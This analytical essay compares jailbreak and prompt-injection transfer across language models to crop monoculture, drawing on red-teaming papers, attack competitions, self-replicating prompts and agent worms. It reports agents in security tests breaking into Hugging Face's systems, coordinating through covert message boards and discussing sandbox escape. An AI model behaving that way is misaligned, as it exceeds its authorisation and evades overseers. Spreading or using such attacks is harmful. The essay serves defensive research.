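To look for the source of this inheritance, the researchers sorted jailbreaks into those that still worked after fine-tuning and those that didn't. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that combine activations into one score, to tell the two groups apart using only the base model's activations. On Llama 2 7B, the probes were more than 80% accurate for all five descendants and generally did better in deeper layers.

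The researchers conclude that transferability is encoded in the representations the model learned before fine-tuning. But the probes might only be recognizing strong jailbreaks. Suppose one prompt barely gets a model to comply, while another moves its activations far from refusal. Almost any further training could make the model refuse the first prompt again, so a probe that measured this distance would predict transfer without detecting any specific weakness. If the same probes turned out to predict which jailbreaks work on unrelated models, they would probably be measuring strength.

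### Attacks from the wrong base

The researchers then tested whether an attacker needed the right base model. They used the guided attack on six models and tried the resulting prompts on the five descendants of Llama 2 7B:

| Model the attack was made on | Range across the five descendants | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, their own base | 54–69% | 60.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1–4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0–3% | 1.2% |
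| Qwen 7B | 0–2% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 0–1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% | 0% |

The low numbers can occur even when the attack works on the source model. On DeepSeek's descendants, the same method averaged 86.8%, and a prompt counted as a success only if it also worked on DeepSeek itself. The method must therefore have worked on DeepSeek at least that often, yet nothing transferred from DeepSeek to the Llama 2 family. Even Llama 2 13B, a larger model of the same generation from the same company, was almost useless as a source. In this test, descent from the same set of parameters greatly increased transfer, while coming from the same company made almost no difference.

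The later version of the paper repeats the experiment with more combinations of source and target, and its results are quite different. Many attacks made on a base model other than the target's own succeeded more than 60% of the time. Attacks made on Llama 2 13B, a weak source, still succeeded about 37% of the time on average. The target's own base was usually the best source, but not always. Attacks made on Qwen 7B worked better on models descended from DeepSeek than on those descended from Qwen.

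The main difference between the two guided attacks seems to be the kind of text. The earlier one searched for strings token by token, while the later one produced prompts that read like normal language. On Llama 2 7B's descendants, using the right base both times, the average success rate rose from 56.6% with the earlier attack to 69.6% with the later one. The gain was much larger with wrong bases, where success rates went from almost nothing to more than half in many cases. Other details may also have changed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readable text.

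Still, the explanation fits other findings. A search through arbitrary strings can find one that exploits quirks of a single model's parameters, much as Schaeffer and colleagues suggested for images. Readable text is less able to exploit such quirks, and different models have learned to interpret it in similar ways. The arbitrary-string attack was like a pathogen specialized on one plant lineage, while the readable-text attack was closer to a generalist.

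### What the descendants inherited

The paper calls its starting models pretrained, but they were chat versions that had already gone through safety training. The models built from them therefore inherited the effects of both pretraining and safety training. The experiment cannot show which of the two made these models vulnerable, so it does not settle the earlier question of convergence versus inheritance.

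The researchers also gave the fine-tuned models another round of training based on human preferences. Across eight base models, the guided attack's average success rate fell from 75.1% to 66.9%. Most of the weakness survived, so it did not depend on the exact form of the safety training. This evidence is limited, however, because the extra round adjusted an existing way of refusing rather than building a new one.

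The second result comes from a defense. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reordered and rescaled parts of the base model in ways that cancel out, leaving its answers to every input unchanged. Then they fine-tuned the altered version. Attacks made on the public version became much less successful:

| Base model | Descendant of the public version | Descendant of the altered version |
|---|---|---|
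| Llama 2 7B | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 23.4% |

The researchers reason that this happens because the altered model has a different internal basis, so attackers can no longer exploit what they learn from the public model. But two networks that give the same answers to all text must be vulnerable to the same text attacks, as Gupta and colleagues' proof implies, so the protection can only have appeared during fine-tuning. Training changes parameters in small steps, and the effect of a step depends on how large the parameters are, so the same data can turn a rescaled model into a somewhat different one. If that is what happened, the altered descendants resisted the attacks because they no longer behaved as much like the base model. The researchers could check this by comparing how far each descendant's answers to ordinary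 prompts had moved from the base model's.

For text attacks, a shared base model may matter mainly because light fine-tuning barely changes a model's behavior. This form of inheritance is weaker than that of *T-urf13*, which breeders passed on intact however many times they crossed the plants with other lines.

### Students and the universal suffixes of 2023

A model can also resemble another because it learned from that model's answers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports distillation experiments in which attacks on a student model worked better on its teacher after the student had trained on the teacher's answers. The same cause may explain an earlier and much more famous result.

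In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed meaningless prompt suffixes on small open models, mainly two sizes of Vicuna, and tried them on commercial chatbots. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the suffixes worked so well on the GPT models.

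The result for PaLM 2 does not fit that explanation well. Vicuna was not designed to imitate PaLM 2, yet the suffixes worked on PaLM 2 nearly as often. Differences in robustness could produce the same ranking, with Claude the hardest target. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a source model of similar strength that had not learned from ChatGPT.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used 13 open models to test whether one suffix could defeat almost any model, as many people had concluded from these findings. They developed three suffixes on each of three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used successfully. To measure success, they replaced string matching with a trained classifier. They also subtracted each model's success rate without the suffix, so that a weak target would not look like evidence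 of transfer.

Some suffixes transferred to MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, neither of which had preference training. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had such training. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They note that OpenAI could have blocked these attacks in the meantime.

They also developed suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves. None of these transferred consistently, even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The Llama 2 result is limited evidence, however, because suffixes developed on the 13B version raised the success rate on that same model by an average of only 4 percentage points, so there was almost no effect to transfer.

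Later figures from *One Leak Away* avoid much of this problem. A suffix attack developed on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B succeeded on 38.4% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 7B, 1.2% to those of Llama 2 13B and 23.6% to those of DeepSeek 7B. Direct attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time on the Llama 2 13B descendants and 64.6% on the DeepSeek ones, so the 13B models were harder to attack, but not by enough to explain the gap in transfer. The transferred attack succeeded about 4% as often as the direct attack on the Llama 2 13B descendants, and about 37% as often on the more distantly related DeepSeek ones.

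A student model can learn when its teacher refuses without becoming as hard to jailbreak. Meade and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 base model on conversations that included answers from Llama 2's chat version. On five sets of unsafe requests without suffixes, this student gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average. But models that had learned to refuse from sample answers, as this one had, were generally much easier to defeat with suffixes than preference-trained models.

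### Two public competitions

Most leading commercial models are closed, so outsiders can't measure their internal similarity or say exactly how they are related, but outsiders can still attack them. The broadest evidence on transfer among such models comes from two large competitions that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

The competitions tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Many of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. These are not quite jailbreaks in the sense used so far, because the user's request is innocent and the agent goes wrong by following the attacker's instructions. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how jailbreaks transfer.

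*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organizers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Their table of sources against targets has three main patterns:

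- Attacks that defeated the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones.
- Models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses.
- Some targets, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost anywhere.

Only the second pattern suggests that relatedness matters, and it has other possible explanations. Both Claude models were hard to defeat, so an attack strong enough to beat one was likely to beat the other. It is also unclear what "family" means here, since a company may build its next model from an old base or train a new one. Researchers can sometimes determine which base was used. *One Leak Away* cites tests that identify the open base model behind a product from its answers alone, with more than 90% accuracy.

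One attack template from the competition worked best within a single model family but also worked on models from other companies. With small changes, it caused violations in 45 to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on each of Cohere's Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) adds a different kind of evidence to support the idea that models in the same family have similar weaknesses. It compared models by their vulnerability profiles, meaning how well several conversation patterns worked against each model on different types of harmful request. Most correlations between the GPT models' profiles were about 0.9. The two sizes of Llama 2 also had similar profiles, but Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than either. Still, two models can have the same profile even if different individual prompts defeat them.

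The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, had 464 participants. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually show no sign of it in its final response. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organizers planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, which matters because results go out of date quickly. When they tried the selected attacks on two additional models, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same company's model from one generation earlier.

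### Strength or kinship

Attacks in the 2026 competition transferred much better in some directions than in others. The 44 selected attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

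Similarity can't explain a difference between the two directions, because Opus is exactly as similar to Qwen as Qwen is to Opus. Base rates can. Suppose we try one pool of attacks on models A and B. By the rules of conditional probability,

P(works on B | works on A) / P(works on A | works on B) = P(works on B) / P(works on A)

Of all the selected attacks, 53% worked on Qwen and 2.5% on Opus, a ratio of about 21. Attacks from Opus should therefore transfer to Qwen about 21 times as often as attacks from Qwen transfer to Opus, whether the two models share many weaknesses or few. This is only approximate because the competition used a separate pool of attacks for each source model, but it is roughly the gap we should expect from the difference in robustness alone.

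To find an effect of relatedness, we have to account for robustness. Attacks that worked on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time, while those that worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded only 1 to 5% of the time. This may be because Sonnet and Opus are related, or because the attacks that worked on Sonnet were stronger, since only 1.0% of attacks on it succeeded. Attacks that worked on a third Claude model, Haiku 4.5, succeeded on Opus no more than 10% of the time, even though Haiku was nearly as robust as Sonnet.

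A simple statistical model could separate these effects. If *T* is the transfer rate from source A to target B, we could fit

log[*T* / (1 − *T*)] = *s*(A) + *w*(B) + *k* × (1 if A and B have the same maker, otherwise 0)

Here *s* is the strength of the attacks that beat A, *w* is the general weakness of B, and *k* measures the additional transfer between related models. If *k* were near zero, being related would add little or no transfer. Only five of the 78 pairs among the 13 models have the same maker, and three of those five are pairs of Claude models, so an estimate of *k* would be very uncertain.

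The organizers interpret the lopsided pattern differently, suggesting that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models use simpler tricks. The attacks on Opus would then be generalists, able to work against many models. This fits the idea that readiness to follow instructions makes models vulnerable in the way a susceptibility gene does in crops. The data fit equally well with some attacks simply being stronger than others, with no single weakness behind them.

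Participants also found templates that worked widely with only small changes. The most successful one accounted for 63 of the selected attacks, all from one participant, and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Competitors could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which the organizers acknowledge may have inflated transfer. A template's record also depends on how widely people tried it, so one that could work on many models will look narrow if its inventor used it only once.

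Selection can also make transfer look rarer than it is. The organizers published 95 attacks that had defeated Qwen but no closed model. Because they chose attacks that had failed elsewhere, the set can't be used to estimate how often attacks on Qwen transfer.

### How separate the training data are

Models from different companies are "trained apart" in the sense that no one copied parameters from one to another, but their training data may have a great deal in common.

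Suppose two companies each take 60% of their training text from the same collection of web pages and 40% from private sources. If both use the whole collection, 60% of each model's data is identical to the other's. If each picks a random tenth of the collection, only about 6% of one model's documents also appear in the other's data, but 60% of its text is still of the same kind. The second pair of models could still develop the same weaknesses, because models learn from general patterns as well as particular pages, even though a count of shared documents would make the two look nearly independent.

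Models can also be connected through training on text written by other models. Vicuna and Koala, another open model that Meade and colleagues tested, were both trained on the answers of larger chatbots. Two developers who share no data with each other can still train on text from the same chatbot, and their models can pick up the same habits of answering and refusing. As chatbot text spreads across the web, developers may train on it unintentionally. This is like two plant breeding companies that keep separate seed stocks but receive pollen from the same field.

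The best way to measure the effect would be to change only the pretraining data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* comes fairly close to this, and changing the data mixture made little difference to transfer. But if the mixtures draw on similar text in different proportions, even the two most different models may have more in common with each other than either would have with a model trained on independent data.

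Li and colleagues varied the overlap directly, but they measured representations and used small models. Researchers could next test models trained separately on different languages, such as the English, Chinese and French ones described earlier, or more capable versions of them. They could give all the models the same safety training in translation, develop jailbreaks on one and try translated versions on the others. If transfer remained high, common web pages could not be the main cause. If it dropped sharply, they would still need to check that the translated jailbreaks worked as well as the originals on a single multilingual model.

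### Weaknesses that transfer tests miss

Corn with normal cytoplasm resisted race T but was still vulnerable to other diseases. Likewise, a model that withstands attacks developed on other models may have weaknesses of its own. The first guided attack succeeded against descendants of Llama 2 7B 54 to 69% of the time when it started from that model, but only 0 to 3% of the time when it started from unrelated bases. Someone who tested the descendants only with the attacks from unrelated bases might have judged them safe.

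Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record in the 2026 competition, and the 2.5% figure understates its resistance to attacks borrowed from other models. At least 22 of the roughly 67 successes behind that figure came from rerunning the 44 attacks developed against Opus itself, so attacks developed against other models succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time. Yet competitors who targeted Opus directly defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For all 13 models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that competitors were running out of attacks that worked.

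A direct attack may fail only because of its own limits. In 2024, Meade and colleagues found Llama 2 13B extremely hard to defeat with suffixes, whether developed on that model or on others. The later guided attack, developed on the same model, succeeded on 58 to 69% of requests to its fine-tuned descendants, and it could do so only by defeating Llama 2 13B as well.

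## Whether attacks spread, and what a mixture of models would change

The fourth premise, that attacks spread between models as a pathogen spreads between plants, is mostly false for ordinary jailbreaks. A corn plant infected with race T released spores that infected its neighbors, which then released more. A jailbroken chatbot gives a harmful answer, but that answer normally contains nothing that could jailbreak another chatbot. An ordinary jailbreak therefore has no equivalent of a disease's reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infection causes.

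Jailbreaks spread between people when someone shares them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on the social network X instead of joining official programs that would silence them. They also cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Whether a jailbreak works matters a little, since people are more likely to pass on one that does, but the amount of sharing depends more on their interest and on how many others they can reach. Using a jailbreak successfully on a thousand copies of a model doesn't by itself bring it to anyone new.

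This removes the main reason that crop mixtures work. In the earlier example, making half the plants immune cut infections 32-fold by the fifth generation because the benefit compounded. A jailbreak sent directly to every model has only one generation, so making half the models immune only halves the number of successes.

### Prompts that copy themselves

AI agents are an exception, because they write emails, save files and send messages that other agents read. A self-replicating prompt gets an agent to copy the prompt into its own output, where another agent may read it. This kind of attack does have a reproduction number. If each affected agent's output reaches *c* other agents, and each of them passes the prompt on with probability *q*, the number is *cq*, and the prompt spreads widely only if *cq* is above 1. If only a share *m* of the agents are susceptible, the number falls to *mcq*,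 so the benefit of diversity would again compound.

Researchers have demonstrated such prompts several times. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, an experiment in which prompts set off cascades through AI applications, and to Prompt Infection, in which they passed directly between models. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an experimental attack that spread over several steps and succeeded 63% of the time across systems built on five different models, so using different models did not stop it.

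One possible reason is that the model doesn't always do the copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some systems, a shared memory stores incoming text word for word and later shows it to other agents. If many companies used the same memory software, that software could be the equivalent of the uniform crop, even if the companies ran different models.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied spread by persuasion, where the model matters more. They gave teams of six agents a programming project and instructed one agent in each team to promote an idea to the others. Another model revised those instructions over many rounds, based on how well each version spread. They counted an agent as infected only if the notes in its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

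A harmful idea, that AI systems should dominate humans, spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more widely. Crop mixtures are effective when a disease infects some varieties but not others. The harmful idea was similarly selective, so we expect it to spread less in a team that combines susceptible and immune models.

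A brief warning in an agent's instructions may be an easier protection than mixing models, since it made the agent almost completely immune. Spread was also low when the first agent could message only one other agent, because the idea had to get past that agent to reach the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

### Evidence from outside experiments

As of late September 2026, there was no known case of a self-replicating prompt spreading in the real world. That month, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had discovered prompts that made agents copy them into emails and files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. The examples show one agent reproducing a prompt, not a chain of agents passing it on. They demonstrate the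 first step of an epidemic but give no estimate of the reproduction number.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026), adds that the tests used relatively weak models and that OpenAI published the finding because the attack was new, not because of any real incident. To train future models to resist, OpenAI has since added self-reproduction to the behaviors that GPT-Red tries to provoke.

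Agents have also influenced one another outside studies of how attacks spread, though by other means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking cybersecurity tests in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal research model. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used a software storage service as a message board, where they posted discoveries and asked for help.

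When agents found ways to reach the internet, they shared them on the board, which helped others do the same. One agent hesitated because attacking a real company seemed unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted permission. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Here, each success made further successes more likely, as in an epidemic, but the agents were exchanging methods and goals rather than a fixed text that copied itself.

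Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents also posted on a public German wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, some of which discussed how to get around security restrictions. Those figures measure how much the agents wrote. To estimate anything like a reproduction number, we would need to know how many agents changed their behavior after reading the posts.

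A language model can also drive a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes this from a prompt that spreads through AI applications. The worm infects computers, and the model works out a separate attack for each one. Because these computers don't need to share a flaw, a mixture of systems should protect less well against this worm than against one with a fixed attack.

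### Copies of one model

Copies of one model are the nearest match to a uniform field of crops. Thousands of businesses may send their customers' messages or incoming documents to copies with the same parameters. An attacker can send the same attack to every business directly, so it doesn't have to spread between copies.

The message board at OpenAI shows how copies of a model can fail in the same way without contagion. The security team erased the board when it rebuilt the storage service in early July, but by July 8 agents had found a new way to leave messages on the service. The second board may not have depended on anything left from the first, since the agents were copies of the same model facing the same problem and could find similar solutions.

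Models with different product names can also be more alike than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that one from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who used both for diversity would have gained almost none, like a farmer in 1970 who planted two hybrids that both had the Texas cytoplasm.

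For copies of a model, *U*(*p*) is the share of all systems in use that run a model the attack can defeat. Which of those systems fail also depends on chance and on what surrounds the model. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the cybersecurity test could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These surroundings affect the outcome as weather affected the blight, but the company can change them.

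### How quickly each can be repaired

Replacing the susceptible corn took until the 1972 planting, but a company that hosts a model can replace it for every user at once. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its own automated testing found a new class of prompt injections. The update included a newly trained model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim as patching such weaknesses before attackers use them.

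A host can also withdraw a model completely, and faster than anyone could have removed Texas-cytoplasm corn from US fields in the summer of 1970. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

But a company can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper reported one to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers who report through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction must sign secrecy agreements that don't clearly allow them to warn other companies whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak. A weakness that several models share may therefore remain in some of them long after one company has fixed it.

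Sources also disagree about how thoroughly companies can repair a model. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Training against automated attacks helps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, but the company also expects that prompt injection may never disappear completely. Seed companies had an easier problem because removing *T-urf13* eliminated the susceptibility to race T.

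A developer cannot recall a model's parameters after releasing them for anyone to download. The developer can publish a safer version, and businesses that want to protect their customers can switch to it, but someone who wants harmful answers can keep using the old one. Corn growers did not have this problem, because they planted new hybrid seed each year and had good reason to avoid the susceptible kind.

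Uniformity makes repair easier, as Geer conceded about identical computers. One change protects every copy of a hosted model, while a business that uses five models from five companies has to wait for five repairs.

### Two models and one attack

A small calculation shows what diversity does when attacks don't spread. Suppose we pick an attack at random from some pool and try it on two equally robust models. Each falls with probability *p*. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

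P(both fall) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both would fall if their failures were independent. The second is the covariance, the extra probability that comes from failing together. Adding the two models' separate probabilities counts the attacks that defeat both of them twice, so

P(at least one falls) = 2*p* − P(both fall)

With *p* at 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both fall | Exactly one falls | At least one falls | Expected number of failures |
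|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 19% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 14.5% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.2 |

The expected number of failures is always 2*p*. Without spread, diversity changes how failures cluster and leaves their average alone.

Suppose an attacker sends the same attack to 1,000 offices. Assume for simplicity that all copies of a model respond alike and that the attack has a 10% chance of working on any given model. If every office uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are compromised and a 90% chance that none are. If half of them switch to a second model with uncorrelated failures, the chance that all 1,000 are compromised drops to 1%, but there is now an 18% chance that 500 are. The average number of compromised offices is 100 either way.

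If the second model is weaker, the average attack success rate rises. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An organization that moved half its work from a model at the bottom of that range to one at the top would raise its average rate from 0.5% to 4.5%, a ninefold increase. Farmers who mix a resistant variety with a susceptible one face the same trade-off, but they gain something in return because the disease spreads more slowly.

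Dividing the probability that both models fall by *p* gives the transfer rate, *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, it is 55%. When the models' success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ differ, the general formula is

P(both fall) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The two cases in the earlier example of 400 attacks have the same transfer rate, but the correlation is about 0.07 when model B is weak in general and 0.47 when B shares A's weakness.

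### When a mixture helps and when it hurts

A mixture helps when an attack has to defeat both models to do harm. Suppose a company lets an agent make a payment only if a second model approves it, and each model alone fails against 10% of attacks. If the two are copies that respond alike, 10% of attacks still get through, as if there were no second model. If their failures are uncorrelated, only 1% get through. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through, so the second model stops less than half of the attacks that defeat the first.

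The pair also blocks more legitimate payments than a single model does. If each model wrongly blocks 5% of them, and these errors are independent, the pair blocks 9.75%. The calculation also assumes a fixed attack. Someone who can keep revising an attack until it works on both models will succeed more often than the table shows.

Even without a rule that two models must agree, a mixture of models helps when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number spread over time. A country can probably cope more easily if a few hospitals lose their systems each month than if all of them do on the same day.

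A mixture of models increases the risk when an attacker can choose the weakest one, because someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one chatbot to provide it. In the table, the chance that at least one model is jailbroken rises from 10% to 19% as the correlation drops from 1 to 0. With ten uncorrelated models, it would be 65%. This kind of misuse is therefore harder when models resist the same attacks. Crop disease has no real parallel, because a spore lands where the wind takes it, while a person can try one chatbot after another.

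The same problem can arise inside an organization. Suppose five agents all read outside email, and compromising any one of them gives an attacker access to the company's files. The attacker has a 41% chance of getting in if the agents run on five uncorrelated models, compared with 10% if they all run on copies of one model. Geer made the same kind of calculation for a network of computers, in which one infected machine was enough to endanger the rest.

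Developers might be able to choose models that fail together less often than they would by chance. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of reducing joint errors, cites earlier work showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. If *p* is 0.1, the correlation could be as low as −1/9, in which case no attack would defeat both models but 20% of attacks would defeat one of them. This pair would be the best possible for a system that requires both models to agree, but the worst for one that an attacker can get into by defeating either model.

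### How often models make the same mistakes

How much a mixture changes therefore depends on the correlation between real models. Most measurements concern ordinary mistakes, not jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues used two public collections of multiple-choice results and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
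|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

After accounting for other differences, models from the same company agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. So buying the best model from each of two companies may provide less diversity than it appears to.

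These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not values of ρ, which depends on how often both models are wrong. The baseline is also low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models might choose them. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did in the analysis by Jo and colleagues.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar designs as possible causes.

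But this method can produce high correlations between forecasters who have nothing in common. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both forecasters' errors include the same outcome, so a surprising result pushes both in the same direction. Suppose two people independently write down random probabilities with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the answers turn out to be yes, their errors will correlate at about 0.86. The figures for the three models may reflect some common bias, but showing that would require comparing them with a baseline like this one.

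A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gives a better sense of how much using different models helps in practice. Each firm used a language model to rank the same pool of applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms all used the same model and got the same rankings, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm picked a model at random from the available set, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

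The mixture therefore helped a great deal, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent. Twenty firms with randomly chosen models excluded about as many applicants as five or six independent firms would have. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so part of the remaining correlation may come from accurate judgment rather than shared error.

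Kim and colleagues also found that when one model judged others' answers, it overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. For this reason, Gradient Institute recommends adding human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimous agreement in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign.

Researchers could estimate ρ for attacks on models from existing data. The organizers of the 2026 competition tried the same selected attacks on all 13 models, which is enough to calculate a correlation for each of the 78 pairs. Researchers would need to allow for differences in robustness, because these limit how high a correlation can be. For example, 53% of those attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and only 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, so the correlation between the two could not exceed about 0.15, even if every attack that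 defeated Opus also defeated Qwen.
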